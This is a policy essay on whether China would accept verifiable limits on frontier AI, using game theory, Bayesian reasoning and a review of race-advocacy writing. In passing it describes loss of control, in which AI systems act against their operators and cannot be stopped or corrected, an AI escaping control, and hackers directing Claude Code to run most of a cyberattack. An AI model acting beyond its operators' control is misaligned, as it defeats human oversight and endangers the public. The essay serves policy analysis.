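# Would China Accept Limits on AI? How Beliefs About a Rival's Intentions Decide Between Racing and Negotiating

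## The question, the actors and the two beliefs

Companies in the United States and China lead the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Western researchers, executives and officials have proposed competing policies for the two governments. Some want the United States to race, meaning to reach advanced AI before its rival, or to keep a lead, without waiting for agreed limits. Others want a deal in which each state limits some of its AI activity if the other does the same. The proposals centre on China rather than Russia or another adversary because no other country's firms come close to the American and Chinese ones at the frontier, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* points out.

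People who favor racing and people who favor negotiating often agree about the danger of AI but disagree about Beijing's intentions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, released the book-length *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, which Kannegieter (2024) reviewed critically in Lawfare. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. All three fear loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can reliably stop or correct them. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Aschenbrenner gives more weight to new weapons of mass death, but he too expects extreme safety risks once AI systems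 start to automate AI research, and he thinks developers may need to pause that process for six months partway through.

Aschenbrenner nevertheless wants the United States to race. In *the free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with weapons twenty to thirty years more advanced destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of a hundred hours. He argues that a government alert enough to fear AI would also see this advantage, and would either break an agreement or expect the other side to break it. He wants the democracies instead to build a lead of about two years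 and use part of it to work on safety.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they argue that leaders who understood the threat would sign a treaty "out of fear for their own lives", and they imagine China and Russia among the powers that might jointly enforce it. They call for monitoring and, as a last resort, military force against a state that presses ahead.

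Part of this disagreement is about the technology rather than China. Aschenbrenner sees a contest that somebody can win, while Yudkowsky and Soares see "a race to suicide". But each view leads to a forecast of what Chinese leaders would do, and each recommendation depends on that forecast. If Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to keep a treaty, he would have much less need for a two-year lead. If Yudkowsky and Soares thought Chinese leaders could never be persuaded, they would expect to get their ban only by forcing it on a nuclear power.

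Politicians sometimes use the forecast as their whole argument. The Center for American Progress (2026) quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, speaking on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A pause stops frontier development for a time. A few days later, several heads of American AI companies, among them Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called for pacing, a milder measure that slows development so that safety work can keep up. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, explain that the calls came then because AI models were helping researchers build better models faster and faster, internal safety incidents were piling up, and most developers preferred to catch up on safety before accelerating further. Bessent's remark addresses none of these reasons, and his argument, if it is sound, would apply however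 dangerous the technology was.

### What exactly is in dispute

Two separate beliefs about China tend to run together in these arguments.

(a) China would accept verifiable restraint, meaning a limit on AI development that the other side can confirm is being followed without relying on trust. The belief is that there is some set of terms that Washington could accept and that the Chinese government would sign and follow, while allowing the checks.

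(b) China values AI safety for its own sake. This means the Chinese leadership would give up something it wants, such as growth or speed, to make an AI disaster less likely, even if no foreign government asked it to or offered anything in return.

Belief (a) is a prediction about conduct, whatever the motive. Whether it holds also depends on the terms and the timing. Aschenbrenner expects China to negotiate once the United States is clearly going to win, because it would then have no better option. He rejects (a) only for the period when the race is close, which matters most to people who want a treaty soon. Some of the necessary checks also do not exist yet. Leicht and Singer describe the science of verification as nascent and say it is not yet clear what is technically possible.

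Belief (b) concerns motive. The Chinese term *anquan* covers both safety and security, so an official who uses it may be thinking of runaway AI systems, foreign hackers or political rumours. In (b), "safety" means preventing large-scale accidents, catastrophic misuse and loss of control. Policing chatbots for political content does not show that a government is concerned about safety in this sense.

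Either belief can be true without the other, which leaves four possibilities:

| | China values AI safety for its own sake | China does not |
|---|---|---|
| **China would accept verifiable restraint** | It signs, and holds back even where nobody can check | It signs for a price, and complies where the other side can check |
| **China would not** | It regulates its own laboratories and keeps foreign inspectors out | It develops as fast as it can, whatever its diplomats say |

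A state may fear loss of control and still turn inspectors away. It might worry that foreigners in its data centres would learn military secrets, or find out how far behind it is. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) describes events in September 2026 that came fairly close to this. When Amodei proposed pacing frontier AI development worldwide, which would need Chinese cooperation, the foreign ministry in Beijing warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". That same month, China published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework, which addresses autonomous agents, cyber threats from frontier models and recursive self-improvement, the hypothetical point at which AI becomes able to upgrade itself. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese AI policy, saw "more common ground than people might assume" between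 Amodei and the Chinese government.

But the episode is an imperfect test of (a). Amodei had tied his plan to keeping the democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible" and to continued export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to named countries or firms. Beijing therefore rejected a slowdown that would have kept China in second place, and we can infer little from its answer about how it would treat a reciprocal offer with inspectors on both sides.

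The opposite case is a state that cares little about safety but accepts limits in exchange for chips. A government that thought loss of control was science fiction could still agree to cap its largest training runs if Washington relaxed the export controls in return. American advocates of the controls would see that as a large concession. Anthropic, for example, argues that the controls help defend the democracies' lead in computing power, which it calls the most important ingredient of frontier models. Such a state might also accept limits to preserve the balance of power. An essay in Lawfare argues that the closer two rivals are in a contest for powerful military technology, the more sense a truce makes for both, since cooperation can help them obtain transformative AI at around the same time. This argument holds even if neither government values safety for its own sake, but only if each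 prefers a draw to a gamble on victory.

Hawkish and conciliatory writers can both go wrong by treating the two beliefs as one. Beijing might refuse to sign a deal even if Chinese scientists and officials sincerely worry about AI, and it might sign one even if the Communist Party cares only about power. How much (b) matters depends on how good the checks are. Motives would hardly matter to compliance if each side could see everything the other did, but a deal would rest entirely on them if neither could see anything.

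### Who "China" is

People who hold either belief speak of China as if it were a person. The Politburo Standing Committee, the Communist Party's top leadership under General Secretary Xi Jinping, comes closest to deciding for the whole country. No ministry could commit China to limits on frontier AI without its consent. Below it, the State Council, the cabinet headed by the premier, turns the Party's policy into plans and regulations. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) describes the Council's 2025 "AI Plus" blueprint for spreading AI through the economy, government, research and daily life.

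Several ministries also have a stake. The foreign ministry answers foreign journalists, so most statements that reach Western newspapers come from its spokespeople, whose job includes rebutting Washington. The commerce ministry administers China's export controls, including those on rare earths, and would naturally be involved in any deal that traded restraint on AI for access to chips. The Ministry of State Security runs foreign intelligence and the secret police, and reports to the Party's top political-legal body, according to Martin (2026), *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*. Its minister, Chen Yixin, published a list of six major AI risks in September 2026. He put the threat to "political security, institutional security, and ideological security" first, and also named two American models as signs of a leap in hacking ability.

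Chen's article appeared in the journal of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the regulator that polices online content. Chinese regulators have kept a register of algorithms since 2022. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told reporters that their attention shifted in 2026 from the content AI produces to the actions it takes. An outside observer looking for rules that would bind a Chinese laboratory would start with the Cyberspace Administration, which has long controlled speech but has much less experience with autonomous systems.

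The companies build the models. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American frontier companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese firms. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are among the best known. With so many firms, a deal would give inspectors more sites to watch and the Chinese government more companies to hold to its promise. Institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also train and test models. They depend on the state for money and employ many of the scientists who speak publicly about catastrophic risk.

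Foreigners meet these people through two kinds of talks. Track I talks are between governments, such as those around the US-China summits of 2026. Track II talks are between unofficial experts, often with officials' knowledge. A scientist in a Track II meeting can speak more freely than a diplomat but cannot make commitments on anyone's behalf. The scientist may also hold views that the Standing Committee has never discussed.

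Different parts of the Chinese state have different aims. Cowhig describes both the state security ministry's warnings and the State Council's drive to use AI everywhere, which are in tension. Local governments offer AI firms funding and cheaper rent while national regulators write rules for the same firms. Views in Beijing also shift. According to an AFP story in Gulf News, *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026), the hacking ability of the newest models was leading Beijing to see the dangers "in a new light".

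Chinese officials repeat the leader's themes, and ministries fall in line once the leadership settles a question, so the state is not a loose collection of independent factions. Chen, for example, also complained that countries ahead in AI invoke national security to justify technology controls. Dmytro Syzov (2026) notes in *Head of Chinese intelligence warns of risks linked to artificial intelligence* that this echoed a speech Xi had given in July. A quotation from one ministry or professor is therefore weak evidence of what China would sign, though it is better evidence of which arguments people inside the system are free to make.

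### Capability and intention

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that on 3 December 2026 the leading Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the American frontier. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on an index that combines many tests, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached about three months earlier. The newest leading American model scored 368.

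Other estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. CAISI, a US government testing centre, examined DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) described the gap between the two countries' top models as almost closed. The size of the gap depends partly on the skill tested. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. All of these comparisons also leave out anything a laboratory has built but not released.

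Still, more testing can narrow these disagreements, because anyone with enough hardware can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and run the tests again. No such test exists for the intentions of the Standing Committee, which outsiders have to infer from words and conduct. A government that expects to bargain has reasons to distort both. It may also have no settled intentions if nobody has yet made it a concrete offer.

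Writers often treat capability as evidence of intention because they lack better evidence. Aschenbrenner says he does not know what the Party intends. He then lists reasons why China could catch up, from its chip production to its speed in building power plants, and advises planning for a full-scale Chinese effort. That is defensible as a precaution, since defence planners routinely prepare for what a rival could do, but it does not show what Chinese leaders want. Observers can just as easily mistake a lack of capability for restraint. If a Chinese company trains a smaller model because export controls have left it short of chips, the smaller model is not evidence of caution, and the company may train larger ones once it has the chips.

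Intentions can also change faster than a country can build factories. Singer attributes Beijing's rejection of pacing in September 2026 to the geopolitical moment, in particular Beijing's fierce opposition to American containment of the Chinese economy. He thinks the position may well change if Chinese companies begin to see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. A Chinese government that favoured restraint while it was behind might likewise change its mind once it had caught up.

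## Formal models of how a belief about a rival changes the best strategy

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. It can show how much a belief about Beijing's intentions ought to matter to American policy, once we assume what each outcome would be worth. In the simplest model, the United States and China each decide whether to race or to restrain themselves, and neither sees the other's decision first. That gives four outcomes. The letters stand for what each would be worth to the United States:

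| | China restrains itself | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States restrains itself** | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| **The United States races** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

China puts its own values on the same outcomes. For China, T is the value of racing while the United States holds back. Arguments about China usually assume that it ranks the four in one of three ways:

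| Game | Ordering | What it implies about China |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | It would like both sides to stop, but would cheat on a deal if it could |
| Assurance game | R > T > P > S | It would keep a deal while it was confident that the United States was keeping it |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | It would rather have an open race than have both sides stop |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. In an assurance game, racing is the best choice only if the rival races. In deadlock, both sides prefer a race to mutual restraint, so they have nothing to negotiate. Chinese leaders might have this preference if they expected to win, or if they thought there was no real risk of losing control of AI.

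Aschenbrenner's prediction that a government would break a treaty, or expect its rival to, combines two of these games. A government is in a prisoner's dilemma if it would cheat even when it trusts its rival to comply. If it would cheat only because it fears the rival will, it is in an assurance game and would keep the agreement if somebody could remove that fear.

An assurance game is more likely if a leadership values safety for its own sake, because a leadership that fears an AI disaster gains less from winning a dangerous race. But a leadership indifferent to safety could also prefer mutual restraint (R) to racing while its rival holds back (T) if a deal brought it enough advanced chips.

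### The threshold

Say an American president thinks China will restrain itself with probability p. If the United States holds back too, it gets R with probability p and S with probability 1 − p. If it races, it gets T with probability p and P with probability 1 − p. Restraint is the better bet when

pR + (1 − p)S > pT + (1 − p)P

which rearranges to p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S). The left side is the gain from matching a rival's restraint, and the right side is the loss from holding back against a rival who races, each weighted by its probability. When R exceeds T and P exceeds S, as in an assurance game, the condition becomes

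p > (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

If R = 10, T = 7, P = 3 and S = −5, the threshold is 8/11, or about 0.73. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Two advisers who accept all four values, and so agree about how dangerous AI is, could still give opposite advice. An adviser who puts p at 0.8 would favor restraint, which has an expected payoff of 7.0, compared with 6.2 for racing. One who puts p at 0.6 would favor racing, which has an expected payoff of 5.4, compared with 4.0 for restraint.

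If verification caught Chinese cheating while the United States still had time to resume work, holding back alone would do much less harm. Raising S from −5 to 1 to reflect this lowers the threshold to 0.40, so both advisers recommend restraint, though neither trusts China more than before. If China could catch American cheating equally early, T would fall too, and at T = 5 the threshold would be about 0.29.

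Changing T from 7 to 11 has a more drastic effect, because it makes racing the better choice at every value of p. If China is certain to hold back, the United States gets 11 by racing and 10 by holding back. If China is certain to race, the United States gets 3 by racing and −5 by holding back. No evidence about Chinese intentions could therefore justify holding back in a single play. Raising S to 1 does not help, because 1 is still less than 3. A deal would have to bring T below 10, either by punishing cheating or by reducing what it gains.

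Inspection alone may not do that. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes judging an agreement by how much a state would improve its chance of winning by defecting first. An agreement that only lets each side watch the other may be easier to break suddenly than one that also slows down a state that defects.

Repetition can also make restraint the better strategy when T is 11. Suppose that the two sides choose again every year and that a single act of cheating ends cooperation for good. A government that cheats gains 1 this year (11 instead of 10) and loses 7 in every later year (3 instead of 10). Restraint is then better for any government that values next year's payoff at more than an eighth of this year's. But Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*,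 that building human-level AI would be a one-time event that ends the game. A government that expects this to happen next year has little reason to fear punishment the year after. In their model, states find it easier to keep cooperating when they expect the event to be far off and when cautious development has high payoffs in the meantime.

### The cost of being exploited

The political scientist Robert Jervis worked out much of this logic for conventional and nuclear arms. His *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) lists changes that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a variable in the formula. Raising R or S, or lowering T or P, lowers the threshold. Anything that makes each side expect the other to cooperate raises p.

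Jervis thought that the fear of being exploited, and so receiving S, did the most to drive states apart. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. His example is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was far enough ahead to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead on the hydrogen bomb, while supporters expected catastrophe if the Soviets got it first. People who disagree about how quickly a lead in AI would turn into military dominance are having much the same argument. The two sides in either debate could hold the same view of the rival's intentions and still disagree about S.

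His "security dilemma" is the problem that steps one state takes to protect itself often make others less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also seize German trade and colonies. An American lead in AI could alarm Beijing in the same way, even if Washington wanted the lead only for defence. China might then race because it feared the United States, and Americans might take its racing as proof that it had always intended to race.

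Jervis also found a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared what would happen if Britain built alone, if Russia built alone and if both built, and concluded that Britain should build. It left out the possibility that neither would. An argument that compares only an American lead, a Chinese lead and a close race omits R in the same way.

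### What statements and acts should do to the estimate

Bayes' rule gives how much an estimate of p should change with new evidence. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose an analyst starts with a 0.30 probability that China is willing to restrain itself, which is odds of 3 to 7. A Chinese official then gives a speech in favour of international limits. An unwilling government would also have diplomatic reasons to give this speech, so the analyst judges that a willing one is only 1.2 times as likely to give it. The odds become 3.6 to 7, and the probability rises to 0.34. Next, China makes a substantial concession that is four times as likely from a willing government, such as admitting foreign inspectors to a large data centre. The odds become 14.4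 to 7, a probability of 0.67. (The concession without the speech would give 0.63.) Both probabilities are above the threshold of 0.40 that applies with verification and below the 0.73 that applies without it.

To raise the estimate from 0.30 to 0.73, the analyst would need evidence about 6.2 times as likely to come from a willing government as from an unwilling one. Raising it to 0.40 would require evidence only about 1.6 times as likely. Eleven speeches like the one above would raise it to 0.73, but only if each were independent evidence, and speeches by officials who repeat their leader's themes are not independent.

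The political scientist Andrew Kydd built a theory of trust between states on this kind of reasoning in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*. In his theory, trusting a state means believing that the state would rather return cooperation than exploit it. A costly signal builds trust when the sacrifice is bearable for a state that wants cooperation but too great for one that plans to cheat. A promise not to train enormous models, for instance, builds little trust when it comes from a country short of chips, because that country gives up little by making it.

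*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites Kydd's book for the case in which two states both prefer a joint pause but each fears pausing alone. In that case, China has to make the same calculation about the United States. If there is a 0.67 chance that China is willing to pause, and a willing China would trust Washington enough to hold back six times in ten, then p, the chance that China holds back, is only about 0.40. American signals to Beijing can therefore raise p by increasing that trust, even if Washington learns nothing new about China.

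### Models of an AI race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first powerful AI in which n teams choose how much safety to give up. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

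At equilibrium, no team can gain by changing its safety level alone. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster at equilibrium is 1 − µ/(en), or zero when µ is at least en. With µ = 1 and full enmity, the chance is 50 percent for two teams and 80 percent for five. With two teams, halving the enmity lowers the chance to zero.

If two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to about 67 percent, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts back on safety to stay ahead. Inspectors could therefore add to the danger if they revealed how close a race was without confirming that anyone was holding back.

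Enmity in this model is a belief about how bad a Chinese victory would be, which is separate from p, the belief about how likely China is to hold back. An American who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as extinction will accept much more risk from American laboratories, even with no opinion on whether China keeps its agreements.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that a state about to lose the race would then have a reason to attack its rival's data centres. An AI that could defeat a great power's military would also be catastrophic if it escaped control, and if it didn't, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. Because of these dangers, both sides would much prefer not to race, which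 makes the contest an assurance game, or what they call a "trust dilemma".

Their illustrative payoffs, with the two mixed outcomes in the order their text describes, are R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. These give a threshold of 1/9 (about 0.11), so they think verification that is far from perfect could still be good enough. But the result depends heavily on their assumption that holding back while China races is barely worse than racing against it. Somebody who feared Chinese domination much more than a dangerous race might set S at −10, which would raise the threshold to 0.58 if the other numbers stayed the same.

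Katzke and Futerman also show how a government might race even when it knows the danger. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90 percent chance of controlling superintelligence. If it holds back, it thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it would consider as disastrous as losing control of its own, even if China kept control. Building carries a 10 percent risk of the worst outcome and holding back carries 20 percent, so a government that cares most about survival will build. It will hold back if it comes to think the chance of China building superintelligence is below 10 percent.

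### When the rival's intentions matter less

If we raise the risk of losing control in that example from 10 to 95 percent, the United States should hold back unless it is more than 95 percent sure that China will go ahead, and even then racing would hardly help. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose view is close to this, want enforcement because China's intentions would still affect whether anyone survived. But those intentions would barely affect whether the United States should race.

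Abraham and colleagues reach a similar result with algebra. In their model, the first country to build human-level AI gets A and the other gets B. If one country accelerates and the other does not, the cautious one has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added risk of catastrophe. Putting their payoffs into the threshold formula gives

p > (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c

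The numerator is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before counting the risk. This gain is 2 when A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25. With these values, if c is 1.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and racing is best at any p. The threshold is 0.5 if c is 4, and 0.05 if c is 40. It also falls towards zero as B approaches A, because there is little point in racing for a lead that brings little lasting advantage.

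Beliefs about China therefore matter most when the shared risk is neither very small nor very large. Roussel and colleagues give formulas that can be used to calculate this middle range. They assume that an AI built in a race has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and they measure the harm from a catastrophe against the value of winning safely. In a winner-takes-all contest between two equally capable states, with little doubt that the technology is possible, both race if each thinks the harm would be less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe win. If each thinks it would be more than about 8.9 times that value, both pause, whatever they think of each other. Between those figures, each wants to pause only if the other will.

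When one state has a large lead, the model allows another outcome, in which the leader pauses out of fear and the trailing state races to overtake it. Americans who worry that China would use a pause to catch up are describing this outcome.

Not every model allows a middle range. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Any safety work that slows a state down then makes it less secure, whatever the rival does. But that definition of security leaves out the damage from a catastrophe, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, adds risks such as misuse and misalignment to a series of race games, which makes cooperation possible under some conditions.

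In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh (2026) model a race between firms that can respond to each other over time. They think the results may also apply to the United States and China. They assume that safety research advances at a fixed rate and that disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm gets ahead of it. When firms use the simplest strategies, which depend only on where the firms and safety research currently stand, only racing can last if the risk is low, and only pacing can last if it is high. At intermediate risk, either can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

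In this version of pacing, the leader eventually pauses while the follower continues at full speed until it catches up. If the same holds for states, a Chinese sprint to close the gap is weak evidence about whether China would accept limits once it drew level. Pacing becomes harder when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts.

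In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask how far monitoring can replace trust when each firm fears that its rival may be of a kind that never stops. If detection is too slow, no amount of trust makes it worthwhile to stop first, and even very fast detection does not remove the need for some trust. Faster detection can also backfire, because a firm then loses little by racing until its rival has visibly stopped. In one example, each firm believes there is only an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. The firms could agree to stop together when detection is slow, but not when it is faster. They become willing to stop one after the other only when it is faster still. So better verification may not always make a deal easier, contrary to what the calculation with S = 1 suggested.

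### Objections to the models

Roussel and colleagues concede that governments contain many people with their own aims, and that an American party facing an election may put the short term first. China's ministries and companies have their own aims too. But p can account for this if it is defined as the probability that the whole Chinese system holds back. That definition allows for firms that evade the rules and for a change of leader, which matters because, as Jervis notes, leaders cannot bind their successors. Including these possibilities will usually lower p.

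Nobody knows the payoffs either, but the threshold depends only on the ratio of P − S to R − T. An adviser therefore has to judge how the loss from holding back alone compares with the gain from matching China's restraint. If they are equal, the threshold is 0.5, and if the loss is three times the gain, it is 0.75. People can still choose a ratio that gives the answer they wanted. This makes the formula less useful for choosing a strategy than for finding out whether two people disagree about what China will do or about how bad it would be to lose to it.

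The two governments may also see the payoffs differently. Abraham and colleagues assume that both assess the risks identically, and they list this as a limitation of their model. If only the United States thought a catastrophe likely, it could be in an assurance game while China was in a prisoner's dilemma. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) suggests that fear might distort either side's assessment. Leaders may focus on the danger of falling behind if they see it as certain and immediate, and an AI catastrophe as only possible and further off.

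The simple formula's biggest problem is that it treats p as fixed, when American conduct can change it. If the United States races because it puts p at 0.3, its build-up may frighten Beijing and push p down to 0.1, making the original pessimism look justified. The United States can guard against this by starting with limits so small that being cheated would do little harm, and watching whether China matches them. This works only if the United States can see what China does, and if the first limits are large enough that keeping them would set back a government planning to cheat.

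## How race-advocacy writing portrays the Chinese Communist Party

Americans who want to race seldom give a probability that China would hold back. They describe the Chinese Communist Party, and readers form their own estimate. The fullest descriptions come from people who work at AI companies or have recently left them. Aschenbrenner devotes a chapter of *Situational Awareness* to China. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, discusses authoritarian governments generally in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and China specifically in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) and *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible futures, one in which the democracies have a commanding lead in AI and one in which China has nearly caught up. Tarun Chhabra, the company's head of national security and a former White House technology adviser, made his case to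 a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025).

| Text | What the Party wants, on this account | Main evidence | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Intentions unknown, but it seeks a China-centred world order | Deaths under Mao, the camps in Xinjiang, Hong Kong, mass surveillance, threats to Taiwan | Secure American laboratories against theft and keep a lead of about two years |
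| *Machines of Loving Grace* | Little on China itself; autocrats will want AI for propaganda and surveillance | Trade did not make China more liberal | A coalition of democracies denies rivals chips and shares AI's benefits with countries that support it |
| *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* | A freer hand for repression at home and aggression abroad | Human rights violations, conduct abroad, industrial strength | Keep China from getting millions of advanced chips |
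| *The Adolescence of Technology* | No stated aim, but it has the clearest path to AI-enabled totalitarianism | AI surveillance of the Uyghurs, suspected propaganda on TikTok | Sell China no chips or chip-making tools, and spend the time gained on safety |
| *2028* | To be the leading AI power, at home and militarily | Xinjiang, hacking, chip smuggling, copying of American models | Tighten controls and lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months |
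| Chhabra | Dominance of critical technologies | Xi's speeches, economic strategy, a hacking campaign run largely by AI | Tighten controls on chips, tools and remote access |

OpenAI has used the same rivalry for a wider range of purposes. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) describes the company's March 2025 submission on the US AI Action Plan, which contrasts American AI built on "democratic principles" with the Party's "autocratic, authoritarian AI". The submission mentions China more than 30 times and invokes it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data. Because OpenAI uses the rivalry to argue even for a copyright exemption, its submission is weak evidence of what agreements Beijing would sign.

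Outside the AI laboratories, Alex Karp, whose company Palantir supplies AI to militaries, has said that either "we own AI" or China and Russia will. His statement leaves out the possibility that neither side dominates, as did the British memorandum on the Seistan railway.

The works in the table base their arguments on four kinds of fact: how the Party rules at home, what Chinese hackers and companies have done, what China could do with a lead, and what its leaders say they want. Any of these might show that China would be dangerous if it got ahead. The choice between racing and negotiating also depends on the separate question of whether China would refuse verifiable limits.

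### Repression at home

Aschenbrenner's case against the Party rests mostly on its domestic record. Amodei and Anthropic add that dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how cruel most people will be. They argue that AI systems that watch and police a population would remove that check. Anthropic notes that state security agencies in Xinjiang, the region where most Uyghurs live, already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. Aschenbrenner thinks that robotic soldiers and police who obeyed a single leader could permanently end the risk of coups and uprisings.

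This is good evidence that powerful AI would make the Party's rule harsher, and Amodei writes that the Chinese people would probably suffer most. It is much weaker evidence about treaties. Aschenbrenner himself credits 1980s arms control with large cuts in nuclear weapons, and America's partner was the Soviet Union, a one-party state with its own history of mass terror. He thinks those agreements were stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so neither could overwhelm the other by cheating. An AI agreement would lack that protection if a lead of a few months were decisive. That objection is serious, but it would apply to any two rivals, whatever their form of government.

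A stronger argument based on regime type would be that a closed state is hard to inspect. China has no free press or independent courts to expose a secret AI project, so a treaty would depend more on technical checks and foreign intelligence. This would be a reason to demand better verification from China than from a democracy, but it would not show that China would refuse inspections.

The Party's concern for its own power could even lead it to accept limits on AI. Aschenbrenner mentions that it might decide AI threatens its rule and stifle the technology with regulation, though he wouldn't count on it. A dictatorship could also agree to cap its largest training runs and remain a dictatorship, with the surveillance it already has. It would give up some improvements to that surveillance, since Anthropic expects frontier models to make surveillance cheaper and more thorough.

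### Espionage, smuggling and copying

Chhabra told the senators that in September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using its Claude Code tool to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and people stepped in only for strategic decisions. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

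*2028* adds smuggling and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting to China $2.5 billion worth of servers containing advanced chips. Anthropic also accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts with American AI services to collect the answers.

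This conduct is more relevant than repression to whether China would keep an agreement, because it involves evading rules. But China never agreed to American export controls, and a company that gets round a rival's embargo is not breaking its own government's promise. Some of the conduct doesn't break American law either. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which they can do because the law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. A Chinese government willing to accept mutual limits might well have allowed all this while no such limits existed, so the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule is not far from one.

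The smuggling is a better argument for strict checks. Firms that evade American customs might also evade Chinese regulators, so even a sincere promise from Beijing would not be enough. However, Amodei argues in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that people can hide a billion dollars of economic activity but would struggle to hide ten billion. He expects AI that outperforms almost all humans to need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. If he is right, a frontier project would also be hard to hide, although hiding chips at home is easier than moving them across a border.

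### What China could do with a lead

*On DeepSeek and Export Controls* bases its case mainly on China's capabilities. If China obtained millions of chips by 2026 or 2027, Amodei argued, both countries would have powerful AI. China might then pull ahead, because it could direct more talent and money to military uses and has a large industrial base. Chhabra puts China's shipbuilding capacity at more than 200 times America's. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview can find software flaws and combine them into attacks by itself. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Anthropic argues, the Party would have been the first able to use it against American infrastructure.

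These arguments strongly support the claim that China would be dangerous if ahead. In the payoff table, they concern what China could gain by cheating (T) and what the United States could lose by being cheated (S). A high T gives China more reason to cheat, so capability somewhat affects p, the chance that China would hold back. The same arguments also give China reason to fear an American lead. Amodei notes in the same essay that the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a durable one. A Chinese planner who believed him might prefer mutual limits to a race that China would probably lose.

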